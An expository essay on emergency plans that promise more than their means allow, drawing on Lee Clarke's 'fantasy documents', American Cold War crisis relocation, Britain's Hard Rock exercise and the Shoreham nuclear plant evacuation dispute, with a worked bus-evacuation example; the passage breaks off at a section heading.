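# Emergency plans as fantasy documents and their record in real disasters

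## What an emergency plan promises and how it can be judged

An emergency plan, or contingency plan, is a document that sets out in advance who will do what, and with what means, in a given emergency. Governments, hospitals, oil companies and, in the last few years, AI developers have written such plans, for events as ordinary as a flood and as remote as a nuclear war. In 1989 the town of Valdez, Alaska, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends and tankers load, had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The sociologist Lee Clarke discovered this in the town's public library, on a research trip after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a nearby reef and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. He told the story two decades later in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*.

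The nuclear plan made some sense, since the end of a major pipeline is a plausible target. Valdez had no spill plan of its own, but in his field report, *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke counted five for the surrounding water, Prince William Sound. They came from federal and state authorities, the Coast Guard and the company that ran the pipeline. These five plans troubled Clarke more than the missing one. Near the end of his trip, he told a former oil worker that they "read like fantasy documents", and the phrase became the central idea of his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. If he was right, an outsider doesn't learn much from knowing that a plan exists and has to look at what is in it.

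### The parts of a plan

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which advises American states and towns on emergency planning, describes what a plan usually contains in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021). FEMA issued a new edition in 2025, and a toolkit for local governments from ICMA (2026), the association of city and county managers, still follows the guide's approach.

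A river town's plan for moving people out before a flood needs a trigger, meaning the conditions that put the plan into effect, such as a certain reading on a river gauge. It also needs to name the official who can act on that reading and assign roles for the work that follows. For every task, FEMA wants planners to settle who is responsible, when the task starts, how long it takes, how much time is available, what has to happen before and after it, and what resources the responsible person needs.

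FEMA tells planners to list every resource the operation requires before considering what the town owns, and then to compare the list with what is available. Neighboring towns may be able to cover part of the shortfall under mutual aid agreements, which are standing promises to lend people and equipment. FEMA asks planners to record whatever nobody can cover, so that it is not overlooked.

The timetable depends on how fast the emergency develops. A hurricane usually gives days of warning, while a serious chemical spill can happen in seconds. Planners mark decision points on the timetable, where somebody must choose between courses of action. For the most important uncertainties they write branches, such as one set of actions if a hurricane follows the coast and another if it turns inland.

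That leaves the planning assumptions, the conditions that planners take for granted. In the river town, these might be that the road out stays open, the telephones work and the bus drivers come to work. Every plan needs assumptions, and FEMA gives them a sensible use during an emergency, as a list of the places where responders may have to depart from the plan once they know the facts. They are also where a plan most easily goes wrong. Auf der Heide wrote in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* that disaster planning is only as good as its assumptions. Even the assumption about drivers, which looks too obvious to question, may be wrong, because emergency workers may leave their posts to look after their families, as Guillén (2001) pointed out in his review of Clarke's book.

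### Paper, planning and capability

On 14 November 1957, President Eisenhower repeated a saying he had heard in the Army, which the Eisenhower Library records as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned it. FEMA is less dismissive of written plans but also values the process, holding that the relationships people form while planning matter as much as what they write down. A fire chief and a hospital manager who have argued over a draft will know whom to call in an emergency, even if nobody consults the plan.

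Eisenhower's saying leaves out capability, meaning the people, equipment and authority that can reach the emergency in time. A town can have a long written plan and a well-attended planning committee and still have no buses. If it has plenty of buses and good drivers but no written plan, it will improvise, and may do so fairly well. FEMA connects plans to capability through the capability estimate, in which a planner assesses whether the jurisdiction could carry out a given course of action with its staff, vehicles, communications and money.

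### What an exercise can show

The obvious way to test a plan without waiting for a disaster is to rehearse it. American agencies distinguish discussion-based exercises, in which people talk through a plan, from operations-based ones, in which they carry out some of it. In the best-known discussion-based exercise, the tabletop, officials sit in a room while somebody describes an emergency, and they explain what they would do at each stage.

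A tabletop exercise is cheap and can reveal misunderstandings, such as two agencies each expecting the other to open the shelters, or an official not knowing that the decision to evacuate is hers. It cannot show that participants are able to do what they describe. If the transport manager says he would send fifty buses, for example, the exercise continues without anyone checking how many of them would start. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers warned its own staff in *EP 1110-2-13* (1996) that a tabletop lacks realism and does not truly test participants' capabilities.

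Functional exercises put managers under realistic time pressure, but the organizers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment, according to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*. Only full-scale exercises involve several agencies turning out with real crews and vehicles. The California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* gives the example of firefighters decontaminating mock victims. Full-scale exercises are the most likely to reveal missing equipment. They also demand the most commitment, according to FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, and this commitment presumably limits how often anyone holds them.

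Even a full-scale exercise leaves things out. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* describes a hazardous-materials team taking instrument readings while a controller walks alongside and tells the team what the readings would be. This is a reasonable way to avoid a real gas leak, but it doesn't test whether the team can get a correct reading in contaminated air. Size is a more general difficulty. An exercise with two hundred volunteers on four buses can test whether drivers find the pick-up points, but not what traffic will be like when the whole town is on the road.

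The emergency-management consultant Tim Riecker argued in *Taking the Reins* (2025) that exercises are usually run to validate a plan, which presupposes that the plan was good to begin with. He finds many of the plans he sees disappointing. Participants who faithfully carry out a bad plan in an easy scenario may come away overconfident in it.

### Functional plans, symbolic plans and fantasy documents

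A functional plan can guide action. A symbolic plan is valued for what it signals to an audience, such as a regulator, the neighbors of a power station or the organization's own staff. One document can be partly functional and partly symbolic. The evacuation map on a hotel door, for example, reassures guests and also shows them the way to the stairs. A fantasy document, in Clarke's sense, is a plan whose writers promise to control a disaster without any tested means of doing so, and which works mainly by persuading people. Clarke used "symbolic plan" as a technical term for the same thing, but it helps to keep the terms separate because there is nothing wrong with reassuring people when the reassurance is true. In *Mission Improbable*, he criticized experts who promise to control unprecedented events as if they could keep that promise. He allowed that the authorities and oil companies may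 well believe their own promises, and he traced such plans to conflict and bargaining among many organizations more than to the scheming of any one of them. Guillén noted that Clarke did not think all planning was useless.

### Five questions

FEMA gives reviewers five criteria for a plan: adequacy, feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance. These are useful, but acceptability and compliance largely concern whether a plan suits the people in charge, the budget and the law, and a fantasy document may do very well on all of these. Alaska's environmental regulators, for example, had approved the pipeline company's spill plan. The narrower questions below are a working test drawn from disaster research and planning practice, and no agency has adopted them as a standard.

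1. Has anyone done the task at this scale?
2. Do the people and equipment exist, and can they arrive in time?
3. Do the assumptions include bad conditions?
4. Have exercises or earlier failures changed the plan?
5. Can those who must act do so without first negotiating for authority?

The question about scale helps show whether planners' confidence comes from experience with much smaller disasters. According to Clarke, spill planners took assumptions that held for small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a cleanup can succeed, and applied them to huge spills with little change. A "no" to this question does not condemn a plan, because nobody has faced some disasters at full size. The plan can then be judged by whether the planners admit this or write as though the large task differed from the small one only in size.

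A town can rely on others for some of the people and equipment in its plan. Many towns have no bomb squad, and FEMA accepts a plan that identifies where one would come from. But planners should also check who else is counting on the same help. If three towns on one river have each signed a contract with the same bus company, each plan may look sound when read alone, even though all three towns are relying on the same fifty buses.

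Anyone judging a plan should ask whether it allows for bad conditions, because the emergency itself often causes them. A storm that floods a town, for example, can also close the road. It would be unfair to demand that a plan succeed in the worst imaginable case, and Clarke conceded that in a true worst case in Prince William Sound, nobody could move at all. He asked only that planners include some adverse conditions, and he found that they had included almost none.

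Organizations nearly always produce a report on the lessons of a disaster, but the report doesn't show that they have learned them. Donahue and Tuohy, in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, concluded that identifying lessons is fairly straightforward but learning them is much harder, with anecdotal evidence of the same mistakes in incident after incident. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that these reports are often fantasy documents themselves, which officials produce to prove that they have "done something". Better evidence of learning would be a revised assumption, a new piece of equipment or a task reassigned to someone able to perform it.

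Authority is the easiest of the five to overlook, because everyone on the list of roles seems to have some. In Alaska, Clarke's informants described organizations in which no one would make an important decision on their own initiative. In the river town, authority might mean that the duty officer can hire the buses at three in the morning without first finding someone who agrees to pay for them.

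The five answers do not add up to a score. A plan can do well on all of them and still fail, and anyone who already knows how a disaster turned out may be too quick to answer "no".

### Fifty buses

A reader can sometimes settle the question about people and equipment with simple arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that the river town must move 10,000 residents who have no cars, and that its plan provides 50 buses with 50 seats each. The flood will cut the road 12 hours after the evacuation order. Loading takes 30 minutes, the drive to the shelter an hour, unloading 15 minutes and the empty return 45 minutes, so a round trip takes two and a half hours.

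Fifty full buses carry 2,500 people, so the town needs four waves. The buses make three round trips and then a final one-way trip, which takes 1 hour and 45 minutes including loading and unloading. On paper, the last passengers reach the shelter after 9 hours and 15 minutes, with almost three hours to spare.

Suppose 20 of the 50 drivers live in the flood zone and are busy moving their own families. Or suppose the residents with cars leave at the same time, and the outward drive takes two and a half hours instead of one.

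| Drivers who report | Outward drive | Waves needed | Last arrival | People moved within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 hour | 4 | 9 h 15 min | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1 hour | 7 | 16 h 45 min | 7,500 |
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 h 15 min | 7,500 |
| 30 | 2.5 hours | 7 | 27 h 15 min | 4,500 |

Either change alone strands 2,500 people, and the two together strand 5,500. Both are plausible. If the drivers' contract also limits a shift to ten hours, every row except the top one requires relief drivers, whom the plan does not mention.

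Planners can use the same calculation to repair the plan. On the slow road there is time for three waves, so the town would need 67 buses, a driver for each, and relief drivers for the end of the last run. The planners could look for the extra buses, give the order earlier, or write down that they can move only some of the residents and decide whom to move first. Any of these would bring the plan closer to FEMA's definition of feasible, which is that an organization can do the critical tasks with the resources available in the time the plan allows.

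These figures still overstate what the town could do, because they assume that every seat is full, that no bus breaks down or stops for fuel, that no passenger uses a wheelchair and that people are waiting at the stop when the bus arrives. Arithmetic like this can therefore rule out a plan but cannot show that one would work. Its advantage is that a reviewer can do it before the flood, so the judgment does not depend on hindsight.

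## Plans for surviving nuclear war, 1950 to 1986

Plans for nuclear attack like the one in the Valdez library were once common. By the autumn of 1983, planners paid by FEMA had completed 1,489 plans for moving Americans out of likely target areas or receiving them elsewhere, and had more than 1,600 still to write. These plans were the last big project of American civil defense, the effort to protect civilians from enemy attack. Congress had put that effort into law with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950.

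### Shelters, evacuation and shelters again

The first civil defense officials asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to start a national shelter system, and received $31.75 million. In *American Civil Defense 1945*, a history published by FEMA, Blanchard (1986) partly blames the officials for the shortfall, because they could not say exactly what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it might save.

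After the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon in 1953, the civil defense director, Val Peterson, decided that the cities were doomed and people would have to leave them. In March 1954 an American test showed that fallout, the radioactive debris from a ground-level explosion, could kill across thousands of square miles. Evacuees might escape the blast but drive into the radiation. The Eisenhower administration kept its evacuation policy anyway. Under one plan, people would dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. Eisenhower also knew that existing roads were inadequate for evacuating cities, and according to the Federal Highway Administration, this helped convince him that the interstate system was needed.

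Every year from 1954 to 1961, cities across the country held a drill called Operation Alert on the same day. *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War*, an official USPS history, includes a photograph of a mail van serving as an ambulance in the 1956 drill. President Kennedy then turned back to shelters, mostly in existing buildings. By January 1969 the government had prepared 160 million shelter spaces, which the Defense Department thought might save 18 to 30 million people. But annual funding had fallen from $257 million in 1962 to $61 million, and by 1977 officials considered the food and medicine in the shelters unsafe. By then the Ford administration had gone back to evacuation, which it called crisis relocation.

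### Moving 145 million people

Crisis relocation meant moving people from likely target areas to rural "host" areas during the international crisis that planners expected before any attack. In 1982 President Reagan confirmed it as the main way to protect the population, and FEMA drew up a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defense program. The most useful account of the program is *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

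FEMA had identified some 400 high-risk areas, including missile fields, bomber bases, submarine ports and about 250 metropolitan areas. About 145 million people lived in them, roughly two-thirds of the population. FEMA assumed it would have three to seven days to move them after the president and the governors gave the order. It expected about 40 percent of Americans to survive a large attack with existing civil defense and up to 80 percent with relocation, a difference of about 90 million people.

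GAO did not evaluate the assumptions behind these estimates. It noted that the 80 percent referred to initial survival, and that longer-term survival might depend on fallout protection, food, water and medical supplies. In a March 1982 paper, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982), FEMA wrote that relocation could be highly effective given several days of warning and high-quality plans backed by working systems. The 80 percent figure therefore depended on days of warning and a system that FEMA had yet to build.

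### Warning, roads, supplies and targets

FEMA expected warning of an attack because it thought Soviet leaders would first evacuate their cities to protect their own people. That would take at least a week, and the United States could respond in kind. This is reasonable, but it leaves little time to spare. If the Soviet evacuation took exactly a week, the president would have four days to notice it, become sure and order an American evacuation that took three days, but no time at all if the American evacuation took seven. Moscow might also interpret an American evacuation as FEMA interpreted a Soviet one, as a sign of a coming attack. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the program, added that the attack must not come too late either, presumably because evacuees could not stay in the host areas indefinitely.

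Planners counted on drivers to be unusually patient. Time magazine reported that under the plan for Washington, drivers with odd-numbered license plates would be asked to wait until those with even-numbered plates had left. State planners worried that the Defense Department might restrict interstate highways for its own use, which would make some of their plans unworkable.

Food and fuel for the evacuees depended on essential workers who would keep working in the target areas. FEMA officials thought 4 million of these workers might need blast shelters, which would cost $3.6 to $6 billion. The program's $4.2 billion price did not include these shelters, which could more than double it.

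FEMA also planned to stock fallout shelters in the host towns with seven days' food, water containers, medical supplies and ventilation kits. It budgeted $1.17 billion for these stocks, more than a quarter of the program's budget, but Congress provided no money for them in 1983 or 1984. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to receive people from Maryland and the District of Columbia, but its planners told GAO that they had hardly coordinated with either.

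FEMA believed that most people would follow instructions that made sense to them, and it cited evacuations in peacetime and in the Second World War. Those evacuations are relevant, but none had moved anything like 145 million people. Clarke later called this kind of reasoning apparent affinity, the claim that an untried task is similar enough to a familiar one for experience to apply. Some people would also have needed more than willingness to leave, and the Center for Defense Information pointed to prisoners, the old and the sick.

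Finally, the plans depended on the Soviet Union not attacking the host areas. Alabama's civil defense director, Sam Slone, told Appel in *A Blast from the Past* that the Soviets could not retarget everything. Scattered people do make a poor target, but fallout would reach many of them without any retargeting, and FEMA itself named radiation as the major hazard for a dispersed population. The unfunded shelter supplies were meant to protect people from that radiation.

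### What existed by 1983

No president ever ordered a relocation, so nobody knows how close it would have come to 80 percent or whether the critics who called it absurd were right. The GAO audit supports a narrower judgment about how much of the system existed.

FEMA wanted 3,135 initial plans for moving and receiving people but had fewer than half of them. It had no completed "enhanced" plans, which were to cover needs such as food shipments and police and fire services for the relocated population. Only 5 of the 30 most populous target areas, where 84 million people lived, had completed the initial plans. States had tended to begin with small, easy places, and FEMA had given priority to areas around strategic bases.

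Where plans existed, local governments seemed to be doing little to make them usable. FEMA and state officials told GAO that local services would face much confusion in a real crisis unless they studied, updated and practiced the plans. Of 3,063 emergency operating centers, from which officials were to direct the response, 2,713 fell short of FEMA's standards. Participation was voluntary, and 39 communities, including New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Houston, had rejected key parts of the program.

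On this evidence, crisis relocation does badly on scale, resources, exercises and authority, four of the five questions in the previous section. It does somewhat better on the fifth, bad conditions, because FEMA also meant to improve shelter near people's homes in case an attack came without warning. A reader of the audit could have concluded this in 1984, without a war to test the plan.

FEMA fairly replied that Congress had not paid for the program. The agency had asked for $252.3 million for 1983 and received $147.9 million, so the program was not necessarily unworkable just because it was unfinished. GAO suggested that Congress consider having FEMA complete every part of the program in a few places to show whether it could work. Congress would have learned more from these than from another thousand initial plans, and FEMA said that its 1984 budget request included such projects.

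### Mail for the survivors

In 1959 the Post Office Department sent every post office a carton of emergency change-of-address cards and a carton of cards for survivors to tell relatives they were safe. By 1981 its successor, the Postal Service, had a detailed manual for using them. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1985), an Oregon magazine, described the manual's instructions for checking the cards for radioactivity and then filing them alphabetically. After an attack, postmasters could burn stamps to keep them out of enemy hands. If Washington were destroyed, headquarters would pass to Memphis and then to San Bruno, California, according to *Nuclear Mail* (Barkus, 1982), an artist's card based on the news.

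A House committee questioned the Postal Service about the plan in 1982. Its civil defense coordinator, Ralph Jusell, assured the members that "those that are left will get their mail", as Time's *Americana* reported. Guillén wrote that members of Congress wanted to know who would be able to write letters or pay bills, let alone read the letters or deposit the payments.

The cards were a sensible idea. People who have lost their homes need to find one another, and the USPS Office of Inspector General (2023) lists helping displaced families update their addresses among the Postal Service's contributions in past crises. If an attack had destroyed only one or two cities, the cards might have been useful. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, reports that postal leaders conceded in 1982 that the plan would be useless in an all-out exchange. If so, they were more candid than the jokes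 about them suggest. The fantasy was to write filing instructions for a war that might leave no trucks, sorting offices or addresses. Nobody ever used the cards, and the Postal Service kept them in stock until 2018.

### Britain's Protect and Survive and Hard Rock

Britain had less empty countryside to move people into, and its government told them to stay at home. The booklet *Protect and Survive*, sold from 1980, explained how to build a refuge inside the house from doors and bags of earth, and advised storing food and water for 14 days. Staying at home avoided the American problems with roads and host towns, but left each household to make its own preparations. The booklet was widely condemned, though *Civil Defence in the 1980s*, an account by Subterranea Britannica, a society that studies underground sites, considers most of the criticism uninformed.

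The government planned a national exercise, Hard Rock, for 29 September to 5 October 1982. *"Hard Luck" for "Hard Rock"* (Eames, 2019) describes it as a central part of an effort to calm public anxiety about nuclear war. The exercise depended on the county councils, and four of them had declined to take part by October 1981, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1981). In November, a report to a Greater London Council committee recommended taking no action on the exercise, according to the abstract of the council's *Civil Defence* (1981). About half the councils eventually refused, by Subterranea Britannica's count.

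On 14 July 1982 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that he was not satisfied with local planning and had postponed the Hard Rock exercise (Hansard, 1982). A week later a minister said only that it would take place when the government was satisfied. Newspapers blamed a boycott by councils with the support of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, according to an abstract in Statewatch's *"Hard Rock" civil defence exercise cancelled* (1991). The two explanations are consistent, since planning was bound to be poor where councils refused to do it. The government had given essential tasks to bodies that would not perform them, and it learned this before the exercise began.

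The exercise would have been an easy test in any case. The journalist Duncan Campbell found that its scenario spared almost every major British city and American base. *Bad Day at Hard Rock* (Campbell, 1982) reported university researchers' calculation that the attack would still kill or severely injure 12 million people. Campbell alleged that officials had changed the targets to make them "more politically acceptable", in the words of a press summary in Statewatch's *Operation Hard Rock* (1991).

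### The case for civil defense

Defenders could justify the plans even if they worked only in part. Blanchard wrote that every government study of civil defense published in the period he examined had found that it could save tens of millions of lives in a nuclear attack. He thought the obstacles were more political and social than technical. FEMA requested about $1.10 per American for 1983. If relocation achieved even a tenth of what FEMA hoped, it would save about 9 million people. Representative Ike Skelton told the House in 1981 that the full program was a small price for the lives it would save.

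The Soviet Union also had a civil defense program, and the Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) put its spending at ten to fifteen times the American level. The paper cited estimates that up to 90 percent of Soviet citizens might survive a massive attack. Supporters of civil defense feared that this gap would let Moscow press harder in a crisis. The foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) argued against the older doctrine that peace required both populations to remain vulnerable.

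Defenders could also object that critics judged every measure against the largest possible attack. Fallout shelters that were hopeless against thousands of warheads might still save many people after a strike confined to missile fields, or after a single accidental launch.

This last argument is a good one for shelters but helps relocation less, because a small or accidental attack is the least likely to come with a week's notice. FEMA had also promised to double the number of survivors in a large-scale attack, so critics who assumed an attack of that size were answering the official claim. The Soviet comparison also has weaknesses. The CIA estimated that matching the Soviet program would cost the United States about $3 billion a year, when it was spending about $170 million, and some analysts doubted that the Soviet measures would work at all.

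The strongest argument for the plans is that partial protection, such as a warning siren or a stocked basement, can help some people even if the rest of the program fails. This applies less well to relocation because, as GAO pointed out, its parts depend on one another. People who reach a town with no food or fallout shelter may have gained little. Dissent's *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"* called the administration's nuclear strategy provocative and relocation a means of carrying it out. Critics also feared that the plans would create false confidence. In 1982 Senator Patrick Leahy told FEMA's director, Louis Giuffrida, that he would "delude this country" into thinking it could survive a nuclear war, the Clinton St. Quarterly reported. Leahy was predicting how people would react to the plans, and neither side offered much evidence on that.

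### How relocation ended

Crisis relocation faded over about two years. In 1984 FEMA began reorganizing its work around functions that all emergencies require, such as warning, communications and shelter, with additions for particular dangers. Blanchard described this as a response to critics who had called Reagan's civil defense budget a "warfighting strategy".

FEMA then requested only $119.1 million for civil defense for 1986, down from the $181.4 million provided for 1985, according to Ferber's GAO testimony, *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Use of Civil Defense Funds* (1985). Giuffrida blamed the federal deficit for the lower request and denied that the need had shrunk, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Housing and Urban Development-Independent Agencies Appropriations for 1986* (1985). The Heritage Foundation, which wanted the program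 to continue, concluded that the cut apparently meant relocation was effectively over.

By 1985 FEMA was spending civil defense money mainly on peacetime emergencies, and in 1986 Blanchard concluded that such budgets could not bring the country to a significant level of preparedness for attack. Congress repealed the 1950 act in 1994. FEMA continued to work on evacuating people who live near nuclear power plants, under a separate and much smaller budget.

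## Evacuation plans for American nuclear plants, 1979 to 1989

FEMA's plans for evacuating people near nuclear power plants covered far fewer people than crisis relocation did. Planners could also learn from a real evacuation around Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's fuel melted on 28 March 1979.

### Who left Three Mile Island

Two days into the Three Mile Island accident, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. He asked everyone else within ten miles to stay indoors and closed schools in the area. His advice to leave applied to about 2,500 people, but by the next day some 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, more than fifty times as many. Both figures come from *NRC Staff's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Bordenick, Hassell and Pirfo, 1984),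 a draft ruling on another plant, Shoreham on Long Island. It was written by lawyers for the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The draft is detailed, but it is an advocate's summary, and the licensing board was free to reject it.

The geographers Donald Zeigler and James Johnson surveyed residents after the accident and used the term "evacuation shadow" for people leaving without being advised to. Of those who left, 91 percent cited safety and at least 70 percent cited conflicting information. Cynthia Flynn's telephone survey for the NRC had similar results, with 91 percent saying the situation seemed dangerous and 83 percent saying the information was confusing. Since most people gave both reasons, neither survey could show whether clearer announcements would have kept them at home. That question became important at Shoreham, because people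 who leave without being asked use the same roads as people in real danger.

### The ten-mile rule

Before the accident, the NRC did not require off-site plans for a license, according to GAO. A utility had to submit only its own plant plan, which covered about three miles beyond the reactor, as Hastie told the Senate. In December 1978 the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed two larger planning zones. The inner zone extended about ten miles, and people there might have to shelter or leave to avoid a radioactive cloud. The outer zone extended about 50 miles, and the main concern there was contaminated food and water. Japan later planned for less than ten miles.

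In 1980 the NRC made planning for these zones a condition of a reactor's operating license. It had to find "reasonable assurance" that the authorities could and would protect the public. President Carter had put FEMA in charge of off-site planning in December 1979, so FEMA reviewed the plans and the NRC normally relied on its findings.

Bordenick and colleagues explained that the NRC set no maximum evacuation time, and they knew of no plan it had rejected because an evacuation would take too long. The rule was meant to reduce the dose people received, even if some were harmed. One licensing board had said that no plan could be expected to work very well in the fastest and worst accidents. This standard is defensible, but it is much weaker than a resident might suppose, because it does not require that everyone be able to get out in time.

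The rule also gave local governments unexpected power. A normal plan depended on county police, schools and ambulances, and a county could refuse to provide them.

### Suffolk County withdraws

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham plant on the island's north shore, in Suffolk County. In 1970 the county executive urged the government to license construction immediately, as LILCO (1983) reminded the NRC. The company and the county later nearly finished drafting a joint evacuation plan, but the county repudiated it on 23 March 1982, according to the NRC.

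On 17 February 1983 Suffolk County decided not to take part in evacuation planning because it had concluded that no plan could protect its residents. Long Island is narrow, and anyone leaving by road has to go west, through New York City. The county asked the NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that LILCO could not meet the rule without the county. The NRC refused, and in May LILCO submitted a plan of its own.

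LILCO (1984) described itself as the first applicant to take full responsibility for off-site planning. It created a Local Emergency Response Organization, or LERO, staffed mostly by its employees and contractors. About 1,585 workers would alert the public, guide traffic, clear blocked roads and check evacuees for contamination, with help from the Red Cross, the Coast Guard and private bus and ambulance companies. An NRC staff witness called it the best off-site plan he had ever seen.

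Suffolk County replied that LILCO employees would usurp its police powers, and it repeated the complaint in *A Local Law Concerning the Protection of Police Powers* (1985). The county largely won the legal argument. In August 1985 an NRC licensing board denied LILCO a license because the county's refusal left the plan inadequate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (ELR). In October an appeal board agreed that LILCO had no legal authority to carry out material parts of its plan, as an NRC official reported in a letter to Congress (Kammerer 1985). A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the county's refusal was lawful, according to ELR's summary of *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987).

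### How many people would be on the road

Licensing hearings on the plan ran from December 1983 to August 1984, with 86 witnesses. Much of the argument was about traffic. An evacuation model takes the number of cars, the times they set out and the capacity of each road, and calculates when the last car leaves the zone. The roads are easy to measure, but the number of cars depends on what people decide to do, so each side also brought opinion polls.

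Pollsters for the county and for LILCO asked people on Long Island what they would do if there were an accident and officials advised everyone within ten miles to leave. LILCO's pollster then gave respondents more information and asked again.

| Where respondents lived | Would leave, county's poll | Families, by county's estimate | Would leave, LILCO's poll | LILCO's poll, after more information |
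|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 miles | 78% | 7,800 | – | – |
| 6 to 10 miles | 70% | 16,000 | – | – |
| Eastern Suffolk | 46% | 27,000 | 38% | 19% |
| Western Suffolk | 63% | 205,000 | 54% | 5% |
| Nassau County | 39% | 175,000 | 32% | 19% |

By the county's figures, about 407,000 families from outside the zone would evacuate along with about 24,000 from inside it, or 17 outside families for every one inside. LILCO's lowest percentages, applied to the same population, still give roughly 113,000 outside families, or nearly five for every one inside. Most of the outside families lived west of the plant, on the way to New York City, so their traffic could back up toward the people who most needed to leave.

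Pollsters on both sides admitted that such answers do not reliably predict behavior. LILCO's experts attributed the shadow evacuation at Three Mile Island to an "information disaster". Officials there had contradicted one another, changed their accounts and told some people to leave without explaining the risk to the rest. LILCO proposed to avoid this with prepared broadcasts, a news center and a public brochure. Its experts cited a January 1982 accident at the Ginna plant near Rochester, New York, where radiation escaped, officials gave timely, factual information, and no mass evacuation followed.

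The county's witnesses thought that fear of radiation mattered more, because people cannot see or feel it and do not know what exposure will do to them. Bordenick and colleagues sided with LILCO, concluding that even a substantial shadow evacuation would not make evacuating the ten-mile zone ineffective.

They had good reason to distrust the polls, but they had little evidence for their own confidence. Ginna was a single, much smaller accident. At Three Mile Island people had actually left, so that evidence did not depend on polls. LILCO's forecast also assumed that the company would communicate well in an emergency, which it had yet to show it could do.

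### Would the drivers come?

The county also argued that emergency workers would look after their own families before doing their jobs. Sociologists call being torn between the two role conflict, and leaving the job because of it role abandonment. LILCO answered with research from the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University. The center's staff had interviewed more than 6,000 members of emergency organizations after disasters, including nurses, patrolmen, road crews and their chiefs. Russell Dynes, a former co-director, testified that they had not found one case of role abandonment. Disasters more often drew too many helpers than too few.

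The county's best-known witness was the sociologist Kai Erikson, who had studied the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in West Virginia. Under questioning, he said he knew of no study that had addressed the county's central claim. A FEMA official who had been at Buffalo Creek after the flood had seen no sign that role conflict stopped emergency workers from functioning. The county's former police commissioner said role conflict had never kept his officers from responding.

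This is strong evidence about floods, storms and similar disasters, though people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they left their posts. It is less clear that it applies to radiation. Some hospital staff reportedly stayed away during the Three Mile Island accident. The sociologist Dennis Mileti, testifying for LILCO, investigated these reports and found that these staff had no clearly defined emergency role. His explanation may be right, but it limits the finding to people who know their role and, preferably, have trained for it. LERO's volunteers fitted that description fairly well, and only 73 of them lived inside the ten-mile zone. LILCO also gave them a way to contact their families and set up a separate relocation center for the families.

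In a county survey in September 1982, 24 percent of school bus drivers said they would report to work first, 69 percent would first make sure that their families were safely out, 4 percent would check on their families and then report, and 3 percent would immediately leave the area. If the drivers did as they said, few would desert but many buses would be late. The Ohio research did not settle whether drivers would be late, since a driver who arrives two hours late has not abandoned his role. The survey might also be as poor a guide to behavior as the other polls.

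Later American evacuations have provided little evidence about radiation emergencies. Dotson and Jones (2005) identified 230 evacuations of at least 1,000 people in the United States between 1990 and mid-2003, but no reactor accident caused one. Evacuation plans near Three Mile Island still relied on the expected number of bus drivers turning up, according to WITF's *Could a Three Mile Island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019).

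### The exercise of February 1986

FEMA and the NRC scheduled a full exercise of LILCO's plan for 13 February 1986, with federal employees standing in for the absent local officials. Suffolk County passed a law that made it a crime to play the officials' roles. The Department of Justice wrote to the county executive about the exercise, and a federal judge blocked the law days before the exercise.

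As in other exercises of this kind, no residents left home. The organizers gave LERO problems to solve, including roads blocked by a gravel truck and a fuel truck. The NRC forwarded FEMA's findings to LILCO with its *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986* (1986). The most serious were a delay in clearing a blocked road and a shortage of copying machines at the news center, which left reporters without printed copies of the emergency broadcasts.

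FEMA also tested what would happen if three warning sirens failed. LERO was supposed to send drivers with loudspeakers through the affected streets. Two drivers took 70 and 78 minutes, and the third had covered only about half the assigned area after 90. The county thought the rules allowed 45 minutes. FEMA considered the drivers' times excessive but classed the problem as not affecting public health and safety.

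FEMA usually makes an overall finding on a plant's off-site planning. It made none for Shoreham because state and local governments had not taken part, according to GAO's *Emergency Planning* (1986). FEMA's witnesses later testified that any finding would have been negative.

After four months of hearings in 1987, a licensing board ruled that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws" in the plan (Frye, Paris and Shon, *Initial Decision*, 1988). LILCO had argued that a flaw was fundamental only if more training, new equipment or simple changes could not readily correct it, so a shortage of copying machines, for example, would hardly count. The three judges answered that a flaw was fundamental if it was pervasive and left the public without reasonable assurance of protection, however easily LILCO could repair it.

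Most of the flaws were in communications. LERO gave confusing and conflicting information to the public and wrong information to reporters. These faults were more damaging than the judges' list might suggest, because LILCO was relying on clear information to prevent an evacuation shadow. In its first full trial, LERO repeated some of the mistakes that LILCO's own experts blamed for the shadow at Three Mile Island.

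### Assuming that the county would help

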